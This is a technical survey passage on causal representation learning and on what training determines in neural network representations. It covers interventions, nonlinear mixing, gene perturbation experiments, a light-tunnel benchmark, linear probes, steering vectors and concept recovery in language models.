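To illustrate the argument with the squares, suppose the learner sees only the left edge x₁ = p − r and the right edge x₂ = p + r, again as deviations from their averages. The unmixing matrix, which turns edges back into factors, has the row (½, ½) for position and the row (−½, ½) for half-width.

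The proof uses Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the edges x = (x₁, x₂). In a linear causal model, Θ is the sum of one term wwᵀ for each latent variable, where wᵀx is that variable's noise, scaled to variance one. The position p has no cause, so its noise is p itself and its weights w are (½, ½). The noise of the half-width r is e = r − p/2 = −¾x₁ + ¼x₂, so its weights are (−¾, ¼). Adding the two terms gives the observational matrix Θ₀, with rows (13, 1)/16 and (1, 5)/16. An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's term.

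1. In environment A, an intervention halves the standard deviation of position. Position's term now has weights (1, 1), and the other term stays the same. Every entry of Θ_A − Θ₀ is therefore ¾. This matrix has rank one, and its rows are proportional to (1, 1), so one latent variable is proportional to x₁ + x₂. That is position.
2. In environment B, a perfect intervention draws the half-width from a standard Gaussian, independently of position. Its weights change from (−¾, ¼) to (−½, ½). These are not proportional, because only the old ones involve position, so Θ_B − Θ₀ has rank two. The rank shows that the variable targeted in B has a cause, while the one targeted in A has none.
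3. Θ_B is half the identity matrix. Position contributes some multiple of the matrix whose entries are all 1. Only one multiple, ¼, leaves a matrix of rank one when the learner subtracts it from Θ_B. The rows of that remainder are proportional to (−1, 1), so the second latent variable is proportional to x₂ − x₁, which is the half-width.
4. The same subtraction from Θ₀ leaves rows proportional to (−3, 1). The noise of the half-width is therefore proportional to x₂ − 3x₁ = 4(r − p/2), which gives the strength of the influence of position on size.

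With more variables, the algorithm first finds those without causes, removes their directions, and looks for the next environment whose remaining difference has rank one. The order and scale of the variables can be fixed only by convention. Because the method uses only covariances, it works for Gaussian variables, which linear ICA cannot separate.

If environment B is missing, a different program could draw p and e independently, put the edges at p/2 − e and 3p/2 + e, and produce the same distribution of edges as the original program in both the observational environment and environment A. Nobody could then tell whether position affects size. Squires and colleagues prove that such a pair of models exists for any number of variables if one variable never receives an intervention. This is a worst-case result. If only environment A is missing, the rank of Θ_B − Θ₀ still shows that one variable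 causes the other, although numerical evidence suggests that the variables are not identifiable.

Soft interventions give weaker results. Suppose the intervention in B only weakens the influence of position, so that r = p/5 + e. The variable r′ = r − p/5 also follows a linear rule in every environment: r′ = 3p/10 + e without the intervention and r′ = e with it. The data fit r, r′, and r plus any other multiple of p equally well. With one soft intervention per variable, Squires and colleagues recover which variables lie upstream of which others, but not which influences are direct.

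### Nonlinear mixing

The map from an object's position and size to pixels is not linear, so the inverse covariance matrix of the pixels no longer has this simple form. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows a nonlinear mixing function but keeps a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. As in time-contrastive learning, comparing the density of the same observation in two environments cancels the unknown volume change caused by the mixing function. The log-ratio of two Gaussian densities is a quadratic function of the latent variables, and this structure compensates for the less restricted mixing. With an intervention on each latent variable, the variables and the causal graph are again identifiable up to order and scale. The theorem depends on the causal model being linear and Gaussian,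 which cannot be observed directly.

In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen and others drop this restriction too, but require perfect interventions and environments in pairs that share a target. The reason for the pairs is easy to see. Suppose two perfect interventions on zⱼ give it the distributions q₁ and q₂. All the other factors of the density are the same in both environments, so

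log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = log q₁(zⱼ) − log q₂(zⱼ).

The left side depends only on the data, and the right side depends on a single latent variable. Any learned variable that plays the same role must therefore be a function of zⱼ alone, provided the ratio varies with zⱼ. Comparing one perfect intervention with the observational environment is less direct because that difference also involves the causes of zⱼ. The latent variables are identified only up to their order and an invertible function of each. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that log-density ratios of this kind underlie several proofs in nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning.

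*Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer et al., 2022) uses pairs of observations taken before and after an intervention, with the noise of the untouched variables held fixed. Suppose a square has p = 0 and e = 0.3, so that r = 0.3. Setting p to 1 also changes r to 0.8, while an intervention on r leaves p at 0. In the earlier work on pairs, a redrawn factor never affected the others. Here, the effects of an intervention on other variables give information about the graph. If the interventions are perfect, each targets one variable, and together they cover all the variables, then the variables are identifiable up to order and an invertible function of each, even when the targets are unknown. Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in fields such as biology. Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can measure it again after an intervention.

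### Fewer environments, or less control over them

Using one intervention per variable requires many environments when there are many variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that about log d environments can be enough for d latent variables in a linear model, if each intervention targets several variables at once. The result does not require known targets or Gaussian noise.

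These interventions are stronger than perfect ones because they remove the target's noise as well as the influence of its causes. The target then stops varying, so the column space of the covariance matrix contains only the directions of the remaining variables. For every two variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first.

Six variables, for example, need only four environments, because there are six ways to choose two environments out of four, and each variable can be targeted in a different pair. The variable targeted in environments 1 and 2 is the only one that varies in both environments 3 and 4. The column spaces of environments 3 and 4 therefore intersect in a single line, which gives that variable's column of the mixing matrix. By the same kind of count, 13 environments are enough for 1,000 variables.

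To recover the graph, Lee and colleagues also need observational data at two noise levels, with a different ratio of the two noise variances for each variable. They prove that the error in the estimated mixing matrix shrinks roughly as 1/√n in the number of observations n. Both results assume that the mixing adds no noise. Measurement noise on every sensor would give each covariance matrix full rank and hide the missing directions.

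Ng and colleagues instead relax the conditions on the environments. Interventions can be soft or perfect, can act on one variable or several, and can have unknown targets. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. But each latent variable must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise (they also treat noise whose variance depends on the causes), and the distribution of the latent variables must change between environments in many different ways.

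The algorithm uses third derivatives of the log density to find the direction of the arrows. If r = f(p) + noise, the log density of (p, r) is quadratic in r, so its second derivative with respect to r is constant, whereas its second derivative with respect to p generally varies when f is curved. A variable without effects can therefore be recognised by its constant second derivative. The algorithm finds one such variable and its causes, fixes them, and repeats the search among the rest. The functions cannot be linear in every environment, because all the third derivatives would then be zero, so the theorem does not cover the linear model used by Squires and colleagues.

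The method of Ng and colleagues recovers the full graph, but it recovers the variables only up to reordering and mixing with certain direct causes. A learned variable may depend on zᵢ and on those direct causes of zᵢ that are also direct causes of every effect of zᵢ. In the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, this leaves z₃ mixed with z₂, because z₃ has no effects and the condition on its direct causes holds trivially. The variable z₂ cannot mix with z₁, because z₃ would then also depend directly on z₁, which would add an arrow to the graph. Ng and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with three variables but did not test the method on real data.

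The table compares how many environments the results require when six variables form a chain.

| Result | Causal model | Mixing | Environments for a chain of six | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | 7 | Order, scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian noise | Nonlinear | 7 | Order, scale |
| Von Kügelgen and others | Any | Nonlinear | 12 | Order, a function of each variable |
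| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear, no noise | 4, and observational data at two noise levels | Order, scale |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Nonlinear | At least 32 | Order, and a mixture with certain parents |

### Gene perturbations

Experiments that disable or activate genes in single cells are the most natural application, because they yield many environments and record the intervention in each cell. In *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues built a VAE in which each perturbation shifts the means of a few latent variables, and the model learns which ones. The latent variables are independent given the perturbation, so the causal graph has arrows from perturbations to latent variables but none between latent variables. This makes the model closer to the methods with an auxiliary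 variable than to the theorems above.

On simulated cells with 15 latent variables, the model reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.79 or 0.88, depending on the type of correlation, compared with 0.40 or 0.46 for an ordinary VAE. Only about half of the links it inferred between perturbations and latent variables were correct, and it found about half of the true links.

Lopez and colleagues also used measurements of about 96,000 leukaemia cells under 212 genetic interventions. The true latent variables are unknown, so they tested prediction. They held out the 30 interventions with the strongest effects, then adjusted only the latent distribution for each, keeping the decoder fixed. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 775.3 for their model, 776.3 for an ordinary VAE and 777.9 for the iVAE. These differences are several times the variation between runs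 but small compared with the scores. The iVAE had fitted new cells under the training interventions better than the ordinary VAE, but it did worse on the held-out interventions despite its identifiability theorem. In a larger data set with 683 interventions, the new model usually did best when they held out a whole biological pathway.

They also note that a perturbation may at first affect one pathway, but experimenters measure the cells hours or days later, when feedback has spread the effect to others. The assumption that each perturbation affects few latent variables may then fail. This is a reason to include arrows between the latent variables, which their model omits.

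The number of cells required was a problem for Squires and colleagues. They fitted their linear model to lung cancer cells with either the unmutated KRAS gene or one of ten mutations of it, taken from a data set of about 90,000 cells. They then simulated new data from the fitted model to see whether their method could recover it. The method succeeded, but because the fitted effects were weaker than in their earlier simulations, they used between one million and 100 million simulated samples, far more than the experiment had supplied.

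Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, address this problem of estimation from limited, noisy data. Their method recovers latent variables more accurately than alternatives on synthetic data and on simulated data modelled on a network of signalling proteins. It requires linear mixing by a matrix with perpendicular columns and assumes that the causal graph and the targets are known, so it leaves out much of what causal representation learning was meant to discover.

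### A physical system with known causes

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) provides a test with real measurements and known true factors. The system is a light tunnel containing a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several light sensors. The five true factors are the three brightness settings and the two polariser angles. Brightness affects the pixels almost linearly until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers dim the light according to the angle between them. Reflections at the edge of the image reveal the individual angles. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five factors from the images.

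The researchers chose factor values that followed each method's causal assumptions exactly, which left the mixing function as the only source of mismatch. They also replaced the tunnel with a noise-free simulator that produces similar images. They tested three methods, favouring ones with public code or code from their developers.

The method of Buchholz and colleagues was run on 10,000 images from each of six environments. On the simulated images, its MCC was 0.89, and its graphs differed from the true one by two arrows. On the real images, the MCC fell to 0.29, the average error in the graph rose to 7.6 arrows, and five different starting points led to very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the lamp, camera and sensors, which the implementation does not model. Part of this noise varies with the polariser angles, so it is not additive.

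A multiview method, which compares different sensors and should recover the factors they share, recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the polariser angles, even when the other sensor measured an angle almost perfectly, because the camera's encoder did not extract the angle from the images. CITRIS, a method for sequences with a record of each intervention, also failed. The average R² between its learned variables and the factors they should match was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues left out a model-selection step used in the original CITRIS work because it needs the true factors.

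Since these two methods did no better on clean simulated data, noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over hyperparameters and had help from some of the methods' developers, but could not tell whether the mixing function, the training procedure or the network design was to blame. Li and colleagues give a reason to suspect the training procedure. On a benchmark called CausalVerse, they found that the effect of causal constraints depends strongly on the training task they are combined with, such as reconstruction or contrastive learning. Research on causal representations has mostly focused on the constraints.

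The light tunnel tests only assumptions about mixing, because a program sets the causal relations between the five factors. Gamella and colleagues stress that success there would not guarantee success elsewhere. After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, they revised the paper to clarify that different settings of the tunnel always give different images, and corrected a statement about R². The scores and the conclusion stayed the same.

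### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Outside such a laboratory, nobody observes the latent variables, so a researcher cannot directly check whether a drug changed one or several of them, or whether it removed all influence of their causes. Squires and colleagues do not expect every small molecule to change only one latent variable, and suggest keeping only those that do.

They also reply that some consequences of the assumptions are testable. If an intervention targets a single variable in their linear model, the change in the inverse covariance matrix has rank at most two. They built a statistical test of this kind, and it worked well in their experiments. The bound rules anything out only if there are at least three latent variables, and it does not carry over to nonlinear mixing. A false model can also pass the test. For example, without environment B, the program in which position affects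 size and the program with independent p and e imply exactly the same matrices.

Another response is to weaken the assumptions, as Ng and colleagues do. They argue that genomics usually provides soft interventions with unknown targets, for example when RNA interference reduces a gene's activity without eliminating it. But their theorem replaces the conditions on the interventions with conditions on third derivatives of an unobserved density, which are no easier to verify. Gamella and colleagues doubt that weaker assumptions are the most urgent need, and want more effort put into reliable implementations of the existing theory.

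Researchers can partly check a model without knowing the true factors by testing its predictions for new interventions. Yi and colleagues point out that two models can agree in every observed environment and differ in a new one, and they derive conditions under which agreement must carry over. The two programs for the squares make different predictions for a perfect intervention on size. In the original program, the intervention makes position and size independent. In the program with independent p and e, changing the distribution of e alone leaves size dependent on position. A researcher could therefore rule out one of the programs by intervening on size, which is the environment that was missing.

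## What training fixes in a network's representation (since 2021)

Researchers train most neural networks to predict something, such as the object in a photograph or the next word of a text, rather than to recover factors. These networks still compute a representation of each input, and many claims about what they have learned refer to directions or coordinates in it. Such claims are more useful if a second training run would give the same representation. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020, published at a conference in 2021) worked out what stays the same between runs in the last layer of a large family of networks.

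### The last layer

Let f(x) be the representation in the last hidden layer, a vector of M numbers. The network also has an output vector w_y for each possible answer y. It computes a score f(x)·w_y for every answer, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·w_y) / Σ exp(f(x)·w_y′),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. In a language model the answers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Roeder and colleagues show that ordinary classifiers, several contrastive methods, and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all have this form.

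The probabilities depend only on the products f(x)·w_y. For any invertible matrix A, replacing f(x) by Af(x) and every w_y by (A⁻¹)ᵀw_y leaves every prediction unchanged, because the new product is f(x)ᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀw_y = f(x)ᵀw_y.

This is the only freedom if one condition holds. Suppose two networks, one with f and w and the other with f′ and w′, give the same probabilities for every input.

1. Take two answers a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, so log [p(a | x)/p(b | x)] = f(x)·(w_a − w_b). The second network must give the same value, so f(x)·(w_a − w_b) = f′(x)·(w′_a − w′_b).
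2. Choose M pairs of answers, and make the M differences w_a − w_b the columns of a matrix L. Build L′ from the same pairs in the second network. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix in front of f′(x) is invertible and is the same for every input.

The condition that such pairs exist is called the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 answers. A language model has more than enough, since its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens and its last layer usually has a few thousand coordinates at most. A classifier with ten classes and a last layer of 512 coordinates has too few, because ten output vectors have only nine independent differences. The part of f(x) perpendicular to those nine differences doesn't affect the predictions, so it can vary between training runs in any way, including nonlinearly.

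The cancellation in step 1 is also used in time-contrastive learning, and Roeder and colleagues present their proof as a simpler version of the ones in nonlinear ICA. But they assume nothing about how the data were generated, so their theorem gives only statistical identifiability up to a linear map. This means that the networks' representations agree with each other up to that map, but the theorem doesn't link them to the true factors.

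### What a linear map changes

Suppose a network classifies pictures of squares, and its last layer holds the position p and half-width r, each as a deviation from its average. If A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the second network's last layer holds (p + r, r), the right edge and the half-width. For a picture with p = 3 and r = 2, and an answer with output vector (2, 1), the first network computes the logit 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The second network has the representation (5, 2) and the output vector (2, −1), so it computes the same logit, 2 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 8.

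| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | Position | Right edge |
| Direction in which only position grows | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction in which only half-width grows | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between these two directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Length of a step of 1 in half-width | 1 | 1.41 |
| Weights of a linear formula for position | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Weights of a linear formula for half-width | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

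A linear probe is a linear formula fitted to predict a property from a representation. Both networks allow perfect linear probes for position and half-width, and so would a network with any other A, because a probe with weights v on the first representation gives the same output as one with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀv on the second. The predictions therefore determine whether a property is linearly decodable, but not the angle between two probes. The probes for position and half-width are perpendicular in the first network and have a cosine of −0.71 in the second, so a small cosine between probes is weak evidence that a network treats two concepts as unrelated.

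Researchers also add steering vectors to a representation to change a network's behaviour. If adding v has some effect on the first network's predictions, adding Av has the same effect on the second's, but adding v to the second generally has a different effect. A probe's weights can also make a poor steering vector. In the first network, adding the position probe's weights, (1, 0), raises the position by 1 and leaves the half-width unchanged. In the second, adding the position probe's weights, (1, −1), raises the position by 2 and lowers the half-width by 1.

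Individual neurons are the least determined part of the representation, since the predictions do not determine whether the first coordinate holds the position or the right edge. Training may still align the representation with certain axes, for instance because an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Such alignment would come from the network's design and the optimiser, and a claim about a single neuron in the last layer depends on it.

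### Evidence from trained networks

Real training runs never reach identical predictions, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close the representations from different runs come to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best. The mean of these correlations is 1 if each representation is a linear function of the other.

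In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation, the mean correlation between two runs reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In a second experiment, networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of the same small photograph. Agreement between runs rose during training, and it was higher with more data and with wider networks, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. A third experiment compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more strongly correlated across the models than three earlier layers were, as the theorem suggests, since it covers only the last layer.

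The theorem doesn't cover the GPT-2 comparison, though, because it requires last layers of the same size, and those of the four models differ. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed this restriction and the diversity condition. They project each representation onto the part that can influence the predictions, and call the dimension of this part the model's effective complexity. If a model's representation has three coordinates but the differences between its output vectors all lie in a plane, its effective complexity is at most 2, and a model with only two coordinates can make the same predictions. They prove that two models with identical predictions have the same effective complexity, and that an invertible linear map relates their projected representations.

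They use this to explain why different language models show similar linear patterns. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Linear maps keep such steps parallel, because a vector that is a multiple of another is still the same multiple after both are mapped. In another pattern, a question such as "Is the text written in English?" is appended to each text, and a plane may separate the texts for which the most likely next token is "yes" from those for which it is "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with a given next-token distribution have such a property or none of them does.

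A linear pattern in one model therefore depends on the distribution it has learned, not on the particular training run. The guarantee covers only the part of the representation that remains after the projection. Without the diversity condition, steps that are parallel in one model's full representation may not be parallel in another's. The theorem also does not explain why the pattern occurs, since it is equally consistent with none of the models having it.

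### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two networks can make almost the same predictions, as measured by the KL divergence that ordinary training minimises, without having almost the same last layer up to a linear map. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 result by Nielsen and three of the same co-authors, who showed how to construct pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose representations no linear map brings close together.

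Very unlikely tokens cause the problem. Suppose that for some input one network gives a token the probability 10⁻⁶ and another gives it 10⁻⁹. This adds about 0.000006 to the KL divergence. But the theorem's proof uses logarithms of probability ratios, and the logarithm of the ratio between this token and a likely one differs by ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 between the two networks. If the networks differ in this way on some inputs and not on others, their representations differ nonlinearly, though the KL divergence barely increases.

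Nielsen and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the logits directly. Write u(x) for the list of all logits for input x, shifted so that they sum to zero, and u′(x) for the other network's list. The squared logit distance d² is the average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² over the inputs. They prove that

mean CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits. With M = 50, μ = 2 and d² = 10, for example, the mean correlation is at least 0.9. The bound weakens if some direction of the representation barely affects the logits, because μ is then small.

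If every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 100 classes, τ cannot exceed 0.01, so this factor is at least about 8,500. With 50,000 tokens, it is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is too weak to help in practice.

They tested the difference in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's predictions. Some students minimised the KL divergence to the teacher, and others minimised one of two versions of the logit distance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the KL students reached 48.0% accuracy and the students trained on squared logit differences reached 49.3%, but their mean correlations with the teacher's last layer were 0.52 and 0.76, respectively. On synthetic data with seven classes, both kinds of student classified 99.9% of the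 points correctly, but their mean correlations were 0.58 and 0.999.

A third data set contained generated images of birds, each labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher's last layer encoded the attributes linearly. Linear probes on the KL students recovered them barely better than chance, which is 3%, while probes on students trained on absolute logit differences came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. A student can thus keep the teacher's classifications but lose its linear encoding of concepts.

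These results support training on logits, but part of the gap may come from poorer optimisation of the students trained to minimise KL divergence, rather than from a weakness of KL divergence as a measure. On the synthetic data and the birds, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence.

Another response is to compare networks by their outputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measures how far apart two prompts are by the distance between the next-token distributions they produce. No change of coordinates inside the network affects this distance. Across ten language models of different designs, the average rank correlation between the models' lists of these distances was 0.88, against 0.62 for distances between activations in a middle layer and 0.61 in the last. A linear map alone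 can change the distances between activations, so the lower correlations do not show that the models' activations carry different information. Picozzi's bounds also imply that some agreement between outputs should be expected from models that all predict text well.

The same idea gives a measure of steering that does not depend on coordinates. For a small steering vector v, the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after adding v is about ½vᵀGv, where G is a matrix computed from the network's derivatives and its output distribution. If A changes the representation, G changes with it and the value stays the same. In 99 tests on 11 models, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.00.

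### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study a network's middle layers, whose path to the output is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues proved that if the later layers hardly distort distances, training determines a middle layer's representation up to a rigid map (a rotation or reflection and a shift), rather than up to any linear map.

Split the network into an encoder f, which computes the representation of interest, and a function g for all the later layers. The theorem assumes that:

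- all training runs that reach the minimum of the loss compute the same overall function g(f(x));
- g is smooth and never maps two representations to the same output;
- for nearby representations, g stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + L and shrinks them by at most the same factor;
- the representations fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

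Let Δ be the diameter of that region and D its dimension. For any two runs with encoders f and f′, there is then a rigid transformation U such that, for practically every input,

‖f′(x) − U(f(x))‖ ≤ c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c_D is a constant that depends only on D.

The proof uses the fact that both runs produce the same output, g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), so the map T = g′⁻¹ ∘ g takes the first run's representations to the second's. Each of its two parts changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Because the region is convex, adding up small steps along a straight line extends this bound to all pairs of points, so T changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ. By a 2001 theorem in geometry, T then lies within c_D √(2L + L²) Δ of a map that preserves distances exactly, which on a convex region must be rigid.

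The matrix A from the squares example stretches some directions by a factor of 1.62 and shrinks others by the same factor. If two networks' representations differ by A, then (1 + L)² must be at least 1.62, so at least one of the networks has an L of 0.27 or more. The assumption therefore excludes A when L is below 0.27 for both networks.

The bound is very loose. Nelson and colleagues calculate that c₃ is about 18.8, and the constant does not get smaller in higher dimensions.

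| L | √(2L + L²) | Bound on the error for D = 3, as a multiple of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6 |

Lining up the centres of the two regions is enough to keep corresponding points from being much more than Δ apart. With three coordinates, the theorem's bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means that the later layers may change distances by no more than about 0.14%. Real networks have hundreds of coordinates, and Nelson and colleagues say that the assumption about distances is hard to test. The theorem gives a reason to expect better agreement when later layers distort distances less, but it doesn't give a useful bound for an actual network.

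Applying it to language models raises a further difficulty. Nelson and colleagues take the last hidden layer as the output of g, citing a result by Roeder and colleagues. That result fixes the last layer only up to a linear map, while the proof above needs both runs to have exactly the same output. One could use the logits instead, since the predictions determine them if the logits are required to sum to zero. But g would then include the multiplication by the output vectors, so that multiplication would also have to nearly preserve distances.

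Nelson and colleagues remove the remaining rotation by whitening the representation and applying linear ICA. They prove that this leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, and that a small error ε before this step becomes at most Kε + K′ε² after it, for constants K and K′. The ICA objective must have a clear optimum, which rules out a Gaussian representation, but the coordinates need not be truly independent.

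### Measuring agreement between runs

In their first experiment, Nelson and colleagues controlled the distortion by varying the activation function from strongly bent to a straight line. They trained pairs of autoencoders with two latent variables on images of handwritten digits. The straighter the function, the less the decoder distorted distances and the better the two runs agreed after the best rigid transformation. But networks with straighter functions also reconstructed the digits worse.

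They then compared pairs of published networks. The table shows the average distance between the two networks' representations of the same input, as a share of the diameter, after each alignment. The first three alignments use the known pairing of the inputs, while ICA is run on each network separately and uses the pairing only to match the resulting coordinates.

| Pair | Reordering and signs | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
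|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct data with random parts removed. For the first pair of masked autoencoders, ICA achieved 59% of the improvement that the best rigid alignment gave over reordering alone, compared with 25% for the language model. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but an error of 13% of the diameter remains where perfect training would leave none, and the linear map does little better than the rigid one. They measured the last hidden layer for Pythia and ResNet, so those comparisons test the older theorem, and only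 the autoencoders test the new one.

### From agreement to true factors

Nelson and colleagues extend their result from agreement between runs to recovery of the true factors by assuming that the process behind the data resembles the model. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the true mixing function must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. The true factors can then take the place of one of the two runs in the proof, and ICA recovers them approximately, up to order and sign. This is an approximate version of the earlier result for local isometries.

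For pictures of squares, the mixing function can be too far from preserving distances for the bound to be useful. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if a square's half-width ranges from R₀ to R, the mixing function changes distances by a factor of up to √(R/R₀). For half-widths between 10 and 20 the factor is √2, which makes the term under the root in the bound, 2L + L², equal to 1. The bound then allows errors larger than the whole range of the factors.

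The method can still work where the bound guarantees nothing. Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four data sets with known factors, without encouraging the latent variables to be independent, and then applied ICA to those variables. The table shows modularity, a score from 0 to 1 for how far each latent variable depends on a single factor. QLAE is an autoencoder that restricts each latent variable to a few learned values.

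| Data set | Plain autoencoder | With ICA | Best of β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

ICA greatly raised the plain autoencoder's score on three of the four data sets but barely changed it on MPI3D, the only one with real photographs. Nelson and colleagues describe the results as state of the art, but their main comparison leaves out QLAE, which scored higher on every data set. Like earlier work, they used the true factors to choose when to stop training and how much weight decay to apply, which was the method's one tuned setting. The scores are therefore best-case results, with three runs behind each, and a user without labels would face the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues described.

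The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of stained cells. The task was to tell cells with an experimentally altered gene from unaltered cells. Cells on different plates also differ for technical reasons, so Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on some plates and tested them on others. The area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Averaged over six genes, it was 0.69 for the original representation, 0.72 after whitening, 0.73 after whitening and ICA, and 0.70 after whitening and a random rotation.

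So more than half of the gain came from whitening. The classifiers were built from decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and therefore depend on the choice of axes. A linear classifier could undo any rotation, so it would gain little from ICA. Nelson and colleagues interpreted the result as a separation of biological from technical variation, and ICA did concentrate the useful information in fewer coordinates. The new axes are useful for this task, but the experiment can't show whether they match the true biological factors, which nobody knows.

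### Does prediction recover concepts?

Some researchers go further and claim that ordinary training to predict labels or words recovers the quantities behind the data. Reizinger and others argued this for classification in *Cross-entropy is all you need to invert the data generating process* (2025). Nelson and colleagues count it among the results that rest on strong assumptions about how the data arise. They add that it is the only one of these results tested on a real model and real data, photographs from the ImageNet-X set, and that the test showed concepts could be decoded linearly but were not clearly disentangled. In the squares example, both (p, r) and (p + r, r) would pass a linear decoding test.

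For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from a model of how text arises. A list c of discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may cause one another in any way. Liu and colleagues then argue that

f(x) ≈ B log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) is a vector with one entry for each possible combination of concept values, B is a matrix and b a constant vector. The last layer would thus be a linear function of how probable each combination is, given the context.

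The result depends on these conditions:

1. The network predicts the next token with exactly the true probabilities.
2. The context and the next token are related only through the concepts.
3. The output vectors satisfy the diversity condition.
4. The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. Write ε for the remaining uncertainty, which must approach zero.
5. The tokens used in the diversity condition, taken alone, imply almost the same probabilities for the concepts. The difference must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
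6. Given the context as well, switching between these tokens changes the log-probabilities of the concepts by at most δ, which must also approach zero.

Liu and colleagues state that the result is only approximate. They do not require the text to determine the concepts exactly, because different emotions can produce the same sentence and a speaker's intent may not show in it at all. They accept that some information is lost as a result.

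A larger limitation is the size of the matrix B. Thirty concepts with two values each have about a billion combinations, so B would have a billion columns but only as many rows as the last layer has coordinates, and such a matrix has no inverse. A linear probe requires the log-probabilities to be a linear function of the representation, which need not hold even though the representation is a linear function of the log-probabilities. To explain why a change in one concept moves the representation in a fixed direction, Liu and colleagues also assume that the context alone almost determines the concepts.

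Condition 5 also works against the conclusion. The entries of B come from the differences between the concept probabilities that different tokens imply, and condition 5 makes these differences small. It therefore shrinks the term that carries the concepts as well as the error, and it is not obvious that the error shrinks faster.

None of the six conditions makes c human-interpretable either. Condition 2 requires c to include everything in the context that helps predict the next token. To complete an unusual name that appeared earlier in a text, a model needs its exact spelling, so the spelling would count as a concept alongside topic and sentiment. Liu and colleagues report that experiments with simulated data and with Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models agree with the theorem. They know which concepts produced the simulated data, but for real text researchers have to propose the concepts themselves.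 A successful probe shows that the model encodes a proposed concept linearly, but not that the concept is one of the variables that generated the text.

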